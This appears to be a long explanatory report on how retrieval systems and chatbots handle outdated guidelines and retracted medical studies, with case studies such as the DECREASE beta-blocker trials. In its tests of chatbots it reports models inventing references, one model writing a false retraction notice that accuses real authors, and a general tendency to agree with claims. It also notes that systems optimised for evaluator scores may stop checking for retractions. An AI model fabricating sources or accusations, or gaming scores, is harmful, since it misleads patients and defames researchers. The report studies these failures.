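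On 100 questions about software documentation, this system answered 90% correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. On questions that named a particular version, the system got 100% and ordinary retrieval got 55%. The advantage was smaller with Llama 3 8B, a small model, where the system got 55% and ordinary retrieval got 47%.

Medical guidelines would be harder to organise this way. Software releases have version numbers, and the questions often included them. A patient who asks about aspirin doesn't mention a version, so the system must assume they want the latest one. Guidelines also change titles, merge and split, which makes their versions harder to link. Guan and colleagues used a language model to find the earlier versions of each guideline, then searched PubMed's lists of similar articles for any it had missed. A mistake at that stage could label a valid guideline as superseded.

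Xu proposes recording when each passage starts and stops being valid, with links to the passages it replaced and was replaced by. The proposed method also ranks passages by how trustworthy their source is and how many other passages they are connected to. In a small test on invented company policies, it ranked a superseded passage first for 13.3% of questions about current policy, down from 35%. But a simpler ranking that used only similarity and time did better, at 6.7%. Including trust in the source seems to have made the results worse, because removing it from the full system cut the rate to 1.7%.

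Xu's formula also halves a passage's time score every 30 days, even while the passage is still valid. That might suit company announcements, but most medical guidelines are still sound after two years, when their time score would be almost zero. A medical version would need to slow the decay to years or, better, rely on the recorded end date.

For the 2016 aspirin statement, such a record would show that the statement applied from 12 April 2016 to 26 April 2022 and would link to the 2022 version. For a question about today, the system could follow the link and leave out the old passage, since Poikarayil and colleagues found that an outdated statement does harm even when the model also sees the current one. For a question about the past, the system could keep the old passage and state the dates to the model in words, which worked well for the large models in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment.

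Those models received end dates that researchers had checked by hand. If the Task Force revised its aspirin advice, every index that held the 2022 statement would keep listing it as valid until a person or program added the end date.

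## Why retracted studies keep being cited

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers in a dated notice not to rely on the findings, which is a clearer end date than most guidelines have. Yet researchers keep citing retracted papers for years, usually without mentioning the retraction. AI systems learn from the articles that contain these citations and search them for answers.

### How a journal retracts a paper

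The process often begins with a complaint, perhaps from a reader who noticed that the numbers in two tables don't match. The editor asks the authors to explain and may ask their university or hospital to investigate, because a journal can't inspect patient files itself. If a mistake leaves the main findings intact, the editor publishes a correction. If serious doubts remain unresolved, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers without retracting the paper. A retraction withdraws the findings, though the paper normally stays online, marked as retracted.

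The Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines many journals follow, calls for retraction when there is clear evidence of major irregularities that make the findings unreliable. Journals often don't act on such problems. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (Lyu, Matbouriahi and colleagues, 2026) cites a check of 95 trials in Cochrane reviews, which raised some concerns about 24 and serious concerns about another six. Journals had retracted or expressed concern about only two of those 30.

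Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, collected 1,330 retracted randomised trials from the database of Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions. Journals initiated 85% of the retractions and the trials' own authors 9%. Problems with the data contributed to 71% of the retractions, and 13% of the trials came from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated papers.

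Half of the trials had been in print for more than 21 months before the journal retracted them, and a quarter for more than seven years. The slowest cases involve a few prolific authors. Lyu and colleagues found that six people had co-written 22% of the 1,330 trials, and that theirs took a median of 14 years to retract, compared with 16 months for the rest. (The shorter figure is probably too optimistic. Many of those trials appeared in the 2020s, and journals may yet retract others from the same years.)

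Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, is one of the six. The scandal over his research broke in 2010, and by 2026 he had 240 retractions, according to Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*. One was a 1987 paper that a journal retracted in February 2026, eight years after his former university recommended withdrawing all the work for which he was the responsible author. A model trained before then could not have had the retraction in its training data, although the grounds for it had existed for years.

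### Citations after the retraction

Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that articles citing retracted papers rarely acknowledge the retraction. They searched open-access articles for passages citing any of 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed. To exclude articles already in press, they counted only those published after the calendar year of the retraction, which left 13,252 passages. They searched each passage and the surrounding sentences for words such as "retracted" and "withdrawn", looked for citations of the retraction notice, and checked the matches by hand. Only 722 passages (5.4%) came from articles that acknowledged the retraction.

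The search could have missed authors who wrote "discredited" instead, but probably not often enough to change the result. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as before the retraction, which suggests that most hadn't noticed it. Notorious papers are an exception. An earlier study found that, from 2011 to 2018, 72% of citations to the 1998 *Lancet* paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism acknowledged its retraction. An AI system's training data is therefore much more likely to mention a famous retraction than an obscure one.

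Most retracted papers are rarely cited after retraction. Half of those in PubMed had no more than two citations after the year of retraction, although one had 844. In a narrower field, *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* examined 887 papers and found that about 70% still gained citations after retraction, and about 30% gained them faster than before.

### How the notice gets lost

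A researcher who saved a paper before it was retracted still has a copy with no retraction notice. Some reference managers now warn their users about retractions, but the saved file doesn't change. Copies on other websites can also lack the notice. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that publishers had clearly labelled about 82% of the official versions in its sample of 120 papers, and warned that copies in university archives may have no label.

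Retraction records in databases also contain errors. In PubMed, Hsiao and Schneider found 47 retracted papers with no year of retraction, and four cases in which the label "retracted publication" was on the retraction notice instead of the paper. In those four cases, a program that filtered out records with that label would have removed the notice and kept the paper. Retrieval systems can lose even a correct label when they split documents into passages, because a mark on the first page won't appear in a passage from the sixth.

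Developers train AI models on Wikipedia, often on old copies. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers through the revision histories of English articles. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations lasted a median of 3.7 years before someone removed them or added a warning.

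The other 28.4% mentioned the retraction from the start. So nearly six in ten of the citations that editors added after a retraction came with a warning, compared with about one in twenty in the journal articles. This may be because Wikipedia's editors are more likely to cite a retracted paper for the scandal around it. Citations lasted longer when academics had cited the paper widely, and editors fixed them sooner when a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. The study doesn't count the bot's flags as corrections, because they appear in the reference list, where many readers never look.

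### Making retractions easier to find

Much of the work of correcting the record is getting each retraction notice into many databases. Crossref, which registers the permanent identifiers (DOIs) of journal articles, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it free to use. Anyone with a list of DOIs can now check it against tens of thousands of retractions. PubMed labels retracted papers and links them to their retraction notices.

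The National Information Standards Organization (NISO), a US standards body, published a recommended practice in 2024 on communicating retractions, removals and expressions of concern. NISO recommends that publishers put the word "RETRACTED" in the paper's title, link the paper and the notice to each other, keep the notice free to read, and promptly send the change to the databases that list the paper. A label in the title is useful because citations and search results show the title. The practice is voluntary and covers only how to announce a decision that a journal has already made.

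A retraction label can't help authors who don't check for it. Xu and colleagues found 847 systematic reviews that included retracted trials, and 324 of these reviews came out after at least one of their trials had been retracted. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* reports that chatbots are unreliable at recognising retracted papers, so they can't replace a database lookup.

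### Sound-looking reviews that depend on retracted trials

A retracted trial can keep influencing advice through a review that pooled its results. Xu and colleagues examined 1,330 retracted trials and found that reviewers had pooled results from 312 of them. The team reproduced 3,902 of the pooled results, then recalculated them without the retracted trials.

| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of pooled results |
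|---|---|
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |

About four in five results kept their direction and significance. Results pooled from only a few trials changed more often, because each trial counts for more in them. Results about harms changed direction more often than results about benefits (11.6% against 8.0%), which is worrying for anyone asking an AI about side effects.

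Removing even a sound trial can change a borderline result, so these percentages don't measure how much bad data misled the reviewers. Results changed about as often when trials were retracted for reasons unrelated to the data, which suggests that some of the effect comes from having fewer trials.

Xu and colleagues next looked for guideline documents that had used the 68 reviews with substantially distorted results, and found 157. Some of these guidelines may still be sound, because a panel may have used a part of the review that was not distorted. The count leaves out guidelines in other languages and those that cited a retracted trial directly.

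One example is a 2006 review of drugs that prevent nausea after surgery. In 19 trials, patients had a 36% higher risk of nausea with droperidol than with granisetron. Only three of those trials remain after retractions, and they show no clear difference. A 2014 guideline cited the review but did not use that result. The review also pooled eight trials on whether droperidol causes dizziness, and found almost the same risk as with a placebo. Journals have since retracted all eight. The guideline nevertheless described the safety of such drugs as "well established", citing the large amount of data and the reviews that summarised it.

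Suppose a patient asks an AI system whether droperidol causes dizziness, and it cites the 2006 review to say that the drug is no worse than a placebo. Looking up the review in a list of retractions would find nothing, because Xu and colleagues included only reviews that no journal had retracted. But the review no longer contains any valid evidence on the question. (Newer trials might support the same answer, in which case the AI should cite those.)

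To catch this error, a program would have to identify which trials went into each pooled result, look up each one and redo the calculation. That is hard to automate from published papers. Xu and colleagues used 60 trained student volunteers to extract the numbers, and still couldn't reproduce 193 of the 4,095 results they attempted.

Review authors seldom correct their reviews after a study they included is retracted. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* cites a finding that only 5% of affected systematic reviews were corrected. Journals have started to retract some of Boldt's review articles because they relied on his retracted studies. A former editor of one of the journals has questioned whether these retractions are necessary and asked why they took 15 years.

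Information from a retracted paper can also spread through the articles that cite it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study that traced one retracted paper through those articles to 161 others. Of these, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it, so searching their reference lists for its DOI would have missed them.

### The DECREASE trials

Surgery strains the heart, and beta-blockers slow it down, so giving them shortly before an operation seemed a sensible way to prevent heart attacks. DECREASE I, a trial of 112 patients led by Don Poldermans of Erasmus University in Rotterdam, reported in 1999 that the beta-blocker bisoprolol cut deaths and heart attacks by 91%. After this trial, American health organisations made the treatment a measure of hospital quality, according to *Quantity Over Quality*. DECREASE IV, with 1,066 patients, reported a further benefit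 in 2009.

In 2009, the European Society of Cardiology gave the treatment its strongest recommendation, class I, for certain patients having high-risk surgery. Poldermans chaired the panel. The guideline's first three authors had also worked on all six DECREASE studies (Cole and Francis, *Perioperative β blockade*, 2014).

In November 2011 Erasmus dismissed Poldermans for research misconduct. Its investigators found no record that anyone in DECREASE IV had been prescribed the study drug, and hospital records often showed no sign of the heart attacks and other events in the trial's database. Poldermans admitted to failures in obtaining consent but denied fabricating results. The investigators at first left out DECREASE I because it was more than ten years old. When they examined it later, too few records remained to confirm or dispel the doubts about it.

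Journals had stopped well short of retracting the DECREASE trials, but people often say the trials were retracted. Wiki Journal Club's *DECREASE-IV*, a summary for clinicians, says so too.

| Paper | What the journal did |
|---|---|
| 2006 study of a blood marker, *Coronary Artery Disease* | Retracted it (reported January 2014) |
| DECREASE I, 1999, *New England Journal of Medicine* | Had not retracted it by November 2017 |
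| DECREASE I follow-up, 2001, *European Heart Journal* | Issued an expression of concern in 2014 |
| DECREASE IV, 2009, *Annals of Surgery* | Had not retracted it by November 2017 |

*Poldermans Papers* (2014) identifies the retracted paper, which was not a trial of beta-blockers. Retraction Watch reported an expression of concern about the follow-up study in *"Wide differences in the memories" prompt expression of concern for Poldermans paper* (2014), and knew of no other retraction. *Analyzing DECREASE trials to estimate evidence of data manipulation* (2017) noted that the original papers on both beta-blocker trials had still not been retracted. According to the journalist Paul Raeburn, the *New England Journal of Medicine* had decided against retracting two of Poldermans' papers or expressing concern about them, and added an editor's note instead.

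In 2017, an AI system that excluded every retracted paper would therefore have dropped the study of a blood marker and kept both trials that shaped the guideline. The DECREASE IV paper, *Bisoprolol and fluvastatin for the reduction of perioperative cardiac mortality* (Dunkelgrun, Boersma and colleagues, 2009), still has an abstract in Erasmus's own repository concluding that bisoprolol significantly reduced cardiac deaths and heart attacks.

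#### What the other trials found

In July 2013, Francis and other British researchers pooled nine non-DECREASE trials. CardioExchange's *European Heart Guidelines Based on Disgraced Research* (2013) reports that 162 of 5,264 patients given beta-blockers died, compared with 129 of 5,265 given a placebo. The pooled risk ratio was 1.27 (confidence interval 1.01 to 1.60), meaning a 27% higher risk of death with beta-blockers. In the two DECREASE trials, the ratio was 0.42 (0.15 to 1.23).

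A standard way to combine two such results is to average their logarithms, giving each a weight w equal to 1 divided by the square of its standard error:

ln R = (w₁ ln R₁ + w₂ ln R₂) / (w₁ + w₂).

The widths of the intervals give weights of about 73 for the nine trials and 3.5 for DECREASE, so the combined ratio is 1.21, with an interval of roughly 0.96 to 1.51. DECREASE has less than 5% of the weight, but including it turns a statistically significant increase in deaths into an inconclusive result. Methods that give small trials more weight would move the result further. The 2009 panel, which had the DECREASE data, saw no clear effect on deaths and a strong reduction in heart attacks.

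The case against the treatment isn't conclusive either. Most of the evidence of harm comes from one large trial, POISE, in which patients started on what some doctors consider a high dose just before surgery. The NHS's *Meta analysis of secure randomised controlled trials of blockade* notes that the remaining data can't settle the question if that trial is a poor guide to normal practice. The British researchers estimated that the guideline might have caused up to 10,000 deaths a year in the UK, but another expert told CardioExchange that such estimates were difficult to prove.

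#### How the guideline changed

A week after the 2011 findings, the European society said it was confident that reliable data supported its guidelines. It kept the class I recommendation until August 2014, when it downgraded the treatment to class IIb, a weak recommendation. It did not advise against routinely starting beta-blockers before surgery until 2022, according to The Hospitalist. For more than two and a half years before the 2014 downgrade, an AI system could have correctly reported a current, top-grade recommendation whose main supporting trials had been discredited.

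The 2014 guideline said it had excluded the DECREASE trials, but Cole and Francis found them in the reviews it cited. The guideline mentioned a benefit in "five high risk surgery studies", but four of those had neutral results and the fifth was DECREASE I. It also mentioned a benefit in six studies that adjusted the dose to reach a target heart rate. In four of these six, no patient died, had a heart attack or had any other event the review counted, so the whole benefit came from DECREASE I and DECREASE IV. Checking the guideline's references for retractions would not have revealed this, because the guideline cited reviews that included the two trials, and the journals had not retracted either trial.

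## What AI systems do with retracted studies

An AI system can mishandle a retracted study in several ways. It may have no knowledge of the retraction from training. It may be able to check online but not do so. It may identify the retraction when asked about the paper but omit it when asked about the treatment. Or it may mention the retraction and still base its advice on the study's findings. Most experiments test for only one or two of these failures, so their results can look contradictory.

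### High marks for retracted papers

Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether a model would bring up a retraction unprompted. In September 2024 they gave GPT-4o mini the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or questioned papers and asked it to judge each paper's quality 30 times. They chose papers that had drawn a lot of attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, because a model was most likely to have learned about those. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem. On the one-to-four-star scale used to assess British research, 73% of the papers averaged between three ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading").

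Some of those marks may have been fair, since journals had retracted or withdrawn only about 70% of the papers. Most of the rest had a correction, an expression of concern or a republished version, and 11 had drawn criticism only outside the journal. Still, a reviewer who knew about the retractions would surely have mentioned at least one.

Two more papers got into the test by accident, with retraction notices in place of their abstracts. They averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, so the model could evidently use a retraction notice when its input included one.

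The researchers also took 61 claims from retracted papers and asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each was true. About two thirds of the answers were positive, and only 1% called the claim false. The model affirmed, for example, that a species called *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known cheetah. The only evidence for the species is a forged fossil, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

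The model was more careful about some prominent health claims. For five of the 61 claims, including ones about ivermectin, face masks and vaccination against COVID-19, it expressed doubt all ten times. Either the training text contained many rebuttals of these claims or OpenAI had added safeguards on those subjects. A claim about an obscure drug would probably have few rebuttals and no safeguards.

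The two-thirds figure is hard to interpret because a claim can be true even if the paper behind it is unreliable. The researchers left out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical violations. But they didn't ask about similar claims from sound papers, so the result may partly reflect a general tendency to agree, like the one GPT-4o showed in DriftMedQA.

### Asking a model whether a paper was retracted

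GPT-4o mini might have learned about the retractions but not mentioned them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, published in April 2026, Thelwall asked three models without internet access directly whether 161 of the same well-known papers had been retracted. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. GPT OSS 120B recognised 29 of the retractions (18%), Gemma 3 27B recognised 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B recognised 19 (12%).

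All three models recognised the same 14 papers, whereas independent guesses at those rates would have coincided on fewer than one, so the models weren't guessing. But all three missed 125 of the 161 papers, and their explanations for the ones they got right were usually wrong. Gemma 3, for instance, attributed the retraction of a paper on superconductivity to fabricated data. According to the journal's notice, the paper misreported where the materials came from and how the researchers had measured them and processed the data.

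The wording of the question may have lowered the scores. The models were told to answer from the title and abstract, and many of the wrong answers said only that the text showed no sign of a retraction. Asking the models what they remembered might have raised the scores. But these were famous cases, so recall of ordinary retractions is probably below 18%.

Thelwall also checked for false alarms, using 34,070 papers that no journal had retracted. Given the full texts, the models wrongly reported a retraction in 55 of 49,032 usable replies, or 0.11%. Nearly as many replies were unusable as usable, because they gave no answer or ignored the requested format. Some of the false reports were elaborate. One model wrote a complete retraction notice for a sound paper, with a false claim that it contained text, equations and figures copied from three earlier works. Anyone who published that notice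 would be making a serious false accusation against real people.

These false alarms don't seem to come from spotting mistakes in the papers. When Thelwall asked the models whether papers contained "clear errors" of method, they flagged most papers in every journal, and Gemma 3 flagged at least 97%. An editor can't use a model that flags nearly every paper to decide which ones to retract.

#### Why rare false alarms still add up

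Suppose a developer wants to clean an index of 100,000 papers, 200 of which are retracted, by asking a model about each one. With Thelwall's best recognition rate and the 0.11% rate of false alarms, the model would produce

200 × 0.18 = 36 true flags, and

99,800 × 0.0011 ≈ 110 false flags.

Only about a quarter of the model's flags would be right. There are 499 sound papers for every retracted one, so even a tiny error rate on the sound papers produces far more false flags than true ones. The model would also miss 164 retracted papers, which is the bigger problem for patients.

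The calculation mixes two experiments, since the 18% comes from titles and abstracts and the 0.11% from full texts. With titles and abstracts alone, the models produced 28 false flags in 48,831 usable answers, or about 0.06%. That rate would give 57 false flags instead of 110, and about two in five flags would be correct. The number of missed papers would still be 164.

Chatbots can wrongly flag papers at far higher rates when given a list of references to check. Retraction Watch describes a 2025 experiment in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list contained 50 retracted papers by the anaesthetist Joachim Boldt, 50 of his papers that had not been retracted, and 32 papers by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers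 and about 4.5% of those by the other J. Boldts.

A rate of 4.5% would produce about 4,500 false flags in the index of 100,000. The rate would probably be lower in practice, because one notorious name appeared throughout this list. The chatbots seem to have treated the name as evidence, which is a reasonable basis for suspicion but a poor way to tell whether a journal has retracted a paper. When the researchers repeated the test with seven of the chatbots three months later, some answers had changed to phrases such as "worth double-checking". Metze considered this hedging useless, since the person asking would still have to check.

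### Looking retractions up

Each retraction is recorded against a particular paper, so a program can look it up by DOI. A lookup returns the same result every time, works for obscure papers, and lets an editor correct a wrong entry without retraining anything. Its errors come mainly from gaps in the database. Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, doesn't call its database comprehensive, because people have to compile it by hand.

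The clearest evidence that lookups help comes from the search tool Consensus. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) describes a study by Weikuan Gu's team, who asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. (Labenbacher and colleagues, whose own test appears below, describe the same study as finding unacknowledged use in more than 70% of prompts, which is hard to square with those counts.)

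In June 2025 the magazine asked four research tools questions based on the same 21 papers. Elicit referred to five of the papers, Perplexity to 11, Ai2 ScholarQA to 17 and Consensus to 18, all without a retraction warning. Consensus then added retraction data from publishers, Retraction Watch and other sources. When the magazine repeated the test in August, Consensus cited only five. The test was informal and covered only 21 papers, but the drop was large, and the added data is a simple explanation for it.

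The retraction warning also has to get from the database into the AI tool's answer. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works?*, compared how several tools handled a famous retraction and one that had attracted almost no comment. Ai2 ScholarQA caught only the famous one, apparently because other articles discussed it. Undermind caught only the lesser-known one, because its record of that paper had "RETRACTED" in the title and its record of the famous paper didn't. The "deep research" modes of ChatGPT and Gemini, which search the open web at length, caught both. Two papers are too few to rank the tools, but the results suggest that catching a retraction depended on whether the sources each tool used happened to mention it.

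Tay also uploaded a copy of the retracted paper and asked for a summary. Neither OpenAI's o3, which could search the web, nor Gemini 2.5 Pro warned that the paper had been retracted. Even when "RETRACTED" was stamped across the pages, they mentioned it only if Tay asked. A patient who uploads a study and asks what it means for her treatment could therefore get a clear summary with no warning that the results are unreliable. Tay suggests that systems extract the DOI from any uploaded paper and look it up before answering.

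### Chatbots and research tools in 2025

#### Ninety-three questions about stem cells

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and Grok 3 about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. Each question gave a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it. Because the retracted paper was the correct answer, a chatbot that named it was at fault only if it didn't warn that the paper had been retracted.

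| Chatbot | Used a retracted paper | Mentioned a retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

Some of these numbers are inconsistent within the article. Its text gives 47 warnings for ChatGPT, but that discrepancy makes little difference. In one place it gives 53 as the number of retracted papers Grok used, which can't be right because Grok and ChatGPT are reported to have had 59 such papers in common. The figure of 69 fits the rest of the results.

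On these counts, ChatGPT gave a warning in about 62% of the answers that used a retracted paper, and Grok in 46%. Both did much better than GPT-4o mini, which gave zero in 6,510, but much of the difference is probably due to the questions. A question that asks for a particular study leads a chatbot to the paper's title or web page, where the word "retracted" usually appears, while a request to grade an abstract does not.

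DeepSeek used only one retracted paper, mostly because it made up papers instead. A test that counted only retracted papers would still rank it the safest of the three.

None of the chatbots wrongly described any of 20 sound papers as retracted. But with so few papers, a chatbot that made this mistake one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

#### Nine free tools and fifteen papers

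Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, came closer to testing the separate abilities. Between June and September 2025, they tested nine free tools on the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted papers. Thirteen of the 15 papers were medical. For each paper, they requested an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether it had been retracted and why. They counted an answer as wrong if it called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction.

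| Tool | All five answers right (of 15 papers) | Paper appeared in overview or list without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |

Copilot was the least likely to include a retracted paper in an overview without a warning. It avoided this mistake on 13 papers, but for nine of them it failed a later question about the paper. It may have left those papers out of its overviews without detecting that they were retracted, perhaps because it never found them. SciSpace handled the overviews of seven papers acceptably but then failed a direct question about each one.

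The three tools sold for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that such tools rely on their own databases, which may not keep up with new retractions. They tested the July 2025 version of Consensus, which may predate the company's improvement.

The ranking among the chatbots means little because the test used only 15 papers. ChatGPT 5's score of 8 is compatible with a true success rate of about 30% to 75%. The last question, "Why is this paper retracted?", also reveals the answer to the fourth, although the tools had to answer the fourth first. A bigger weakness is that the researchers never asked the tools whether a sound paper was retracted, so a tool that always answered yes would have passed the fourth question on all 15 papers.

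The same study separately assessed OpenEvidence, a tool for health professionals that covers only medical literature. The tool had data on only some of the papers. Labenbacher and colleagues report that it performed strongly on topic overviews but had low accuracy in identifying retracted papers, though the main article gives no counts. A doctor might therefore get a good overview of a treatment from OpenEvidence but a wrong answer about whether a particular trial had been retracted.

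All of these tools have since changed, and no published study seems to have tested the leading models of late 2026 with web search on. HoangHa's dataset *retraction* contains raw answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and other models from early 2026, but nearly all of the models answered without web access, and the dataset's description gives no scores. Today's models search far more readily than GPT-4o mini did, so they probably catch more retractions, but nobody has measured how often they check without being asked.

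### Omit the paper, flag it or explain it

Removing retracted papers from the index is the simplest policy, and Tay recommends it as the default for academic search tools. It suits a patient who asks whether a drug works, because she needs an answer based on the remaining evidence and a list of discredited trials would only distract her.

Removing a retracted paper works badly when the question is about that paper. A parent may ask where the idea that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism came from. A system without the 1998 *Lancet* paper could answer that the vaccine doesn't cause autism, but it couldn't explain how the belief started or why the journal retracted the study. Labenbacher and colleagues therefore think that tools for evidence synthesis should exclude or clearly flag retracted papers, while general chatbots should often keep them and tell users they are retracted.

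A patient who started a drug because of a retracted study needs an explanation too. If the chatbot gives her only the new answer, she can't tell whether the evidence changed or the chatbot made a mistake. A useful chatbot would tell her that the study her doctor relied on has been retracted, describe what other research shows, and warn her not to stop the drug without medical advice.

How a retracted finding should be treated depends on why the paper was retracted. Thelwall and colleagues point out that fraud and serious mistakes leave a finding without reliable support, while plagiarism, duplicate publication and ethical violations do not necessarily do so.

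| Reason for retraction | What to do with the finding |
|---|---|
| Fabricated data or a serious error | Use it only if other studies support it |
| Plagiarism | Cite the original work |
| Duplicate publication | Cite the version that still stands, and count its patients once |
| Ethical violation | May still be sound, so whether to use it is a policy choice |
| Compromised peer review | Treat it as unverified and look for independent evidence |

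When a paper is retracted for plagiarism, authors can simply cite the paper it copied instead, but they often do not. *Post retraction citations in context* describes a 2007 review of biomarkers for cell damage in cancer research, which the journal retracted within ten months for copying whole sentences from an earlier paper. More than a hundred later articles cited the retracted review, and none of those from 2015 and 2016 cited the earlier paper.

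Retractions for compromised peer review are harder to deal with. *Retracted* (2023), a notice from the publisher Hindawi about a program for detecting cancer in CT scans, reports systematic manipulation of the review process. The publisher says it can't vouch for the article's reliability, but it doesn't say that the program fails to detect cancer. Concluding from the retraction that the program doesn't work would be as unjustified as citing the study as evidence that it does.

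Some retracted papers also have a valid replacement. One of the 15 in Labenbacher and colleagues' test is the 2013 report of a large Spanish trial of the Mediterranean diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted it in 2018 because of problems with how some participants had been assigned to diets, and published a corrected analysis at the same time. A chatbot that warned about the 2013 report without mentioning the corrected analysis would leave the reader thinking that the whole trial was invalid.

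When given retraction notices, models seem able to sort them by reason. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 5 each classify 16,663 notices as fraud, not fraud or unclear. The two models disagreed on only 297, which a third model settled, and the process identified 1,540 papers as retracted for fraud. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since two models can make the same mistake, and a vague notice gives them little information about the reason. But a system that looked up a retraction could also fetch the notice and use the stated reason in its answer.

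AI systems won't do any of this reliably if developers reward something else. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, warns that automated evaluators tend to favour fluent, confident claims, and that a system trained or selected on their scores can stop taking retractions into account unless the evaluators score that too. A score that counted every mention of a retracted paper as a failure would also penalise good answers, such as the chatbot's explanation of the *Lancet* paper to the parent.

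### Predicting which papers will be retracted

Databases can't flag a paper that no journal has retracted, such as the two DECREASE trials. Some researchers are therefore training programs to estimate the risk that a paper will be retracted. In *Pub-Guard-LLM*, Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025) built one from Llama 3.1 8B using 12,192 retracted and non-retracted biomedical articles. The program reads a paper's title and abstract, along with measures of the standing of its authors, their institutions and the journal, then gives a verdict and an explanation.

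A program specially trained to flag retracted papers had an average F1 score of 76.2 out of 100. F1 combines the share of retracted papers that a program catches with the share of its flags that are correct. The best of the simpler programs scored 66.9, and a Llama model without the special training scored 36.6.

That performance would be much less useful on a realistic collection. Between 22% and 39% of the papers in each test set were retracted, compared with 0.2% in the index of 100,000 papers. If the program catches 76% of retracted papers, and 76% of its flags are correct when 30% of the papers are retracted, it wrongly flags about 10% of the sound papers. In the index, it would catch about 152 of the 200 retracted papers and flag roughly 10,000 others. Some of those might deserve an investigation, but no editor could investigate them all.

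Much of the program's success also depends on reputation. Without information about authors, institutions and journals, its F1 score fell to 66.5. When Chen and colleagues compared its verdicts on similar papers from more and less prestigious sources, they found signs of bias linked to low-ranked journals in 46% of 2,192 cases. Having separate models argue for and against each paper cut detected biases of all kinds by 30% but lowered F1 by about three points. Giving the program related articles to compare cut them by 81% but lowered F1 to 49.9.

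A program like this also learns which papers journals have chosen to retract, and those aren't always the worst ones. Publishers sometimes retract thousands of papers at once, and a program could learn to recognise the publisher instead of the faults in the papers. *Predicting retracted research*, a similar project, left out conference papers partly because one engineering institute had retracted more than 10,000 of them.

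Chen and colleagues say that nobody should use their program to accuse researchers of misconduct or reject manuscripts automatically, and that its output should only support careful human review. Even as an aid to reviewers, it might miss the most damaging cases. DECREASE I came from a prominent researcher and appeared in one of the most prestigious medical journals, so its reputation would probably have counted in its favour.

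## When health authorities disagree about which advice is current

No single body settles disagreements between health authorities, such as their conflicting advice on aspirin for people in their sixties. A program therefore can't look up which recommendation is current the way it can look up whether a journal has retracted one of its papers.

Outdated advice has an end date, although someone may have to search for it, but there is no single end date when health authorities disagree. A dispute often begins when one authority changes its advice and another keeps the old version. The old advice then lapses for patients under the first authority but stays in force for patients under the second. In the notation for validity periods, g(t) becomes g(t, a), where a is the authority that applies to the patient. The same sentence can score 1 for a child in one place and 0 for a child in another on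 the same day.

### How the American vaccine schedule split

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the federal childhood vaccine schedule on the advice of a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). The panel's votes also affect what families pay, because federal laws on private insurance and Medicaid refer to its recommendations (Medical Economics, 2026). In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed every member. Some of the replacements were prominent vaccine sceptics, according to *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* (Brown, 2026).

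One of the changes that followed concerned the vaccine for hepatitis B, a virus that can cause serious liver disease and pass from mother to baby at birth. American babies had routinely received their first dose as newborns. In December 2025 the CDC left the decision about that dose to parents and clinicians if the mother had tested negative for the virus. Kennedy's department, HHS, said in *CDC Adopts Individual-Based Decision-Making for Hepatitis B Immunization* (2025) that babies who skipped the newborn dose should wait until they were at least two months old to start the vaccine.

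Three weeks later the government cut the schedule from 17 routine recommendations to 11. The vaccines no longer routinely recommended included those against hepatitis A and B, influenza and rotavirus, according to AusDoc's *Doctors win injunction blocking vaccine decisions by RFK Jr’s hand-picked committee*.

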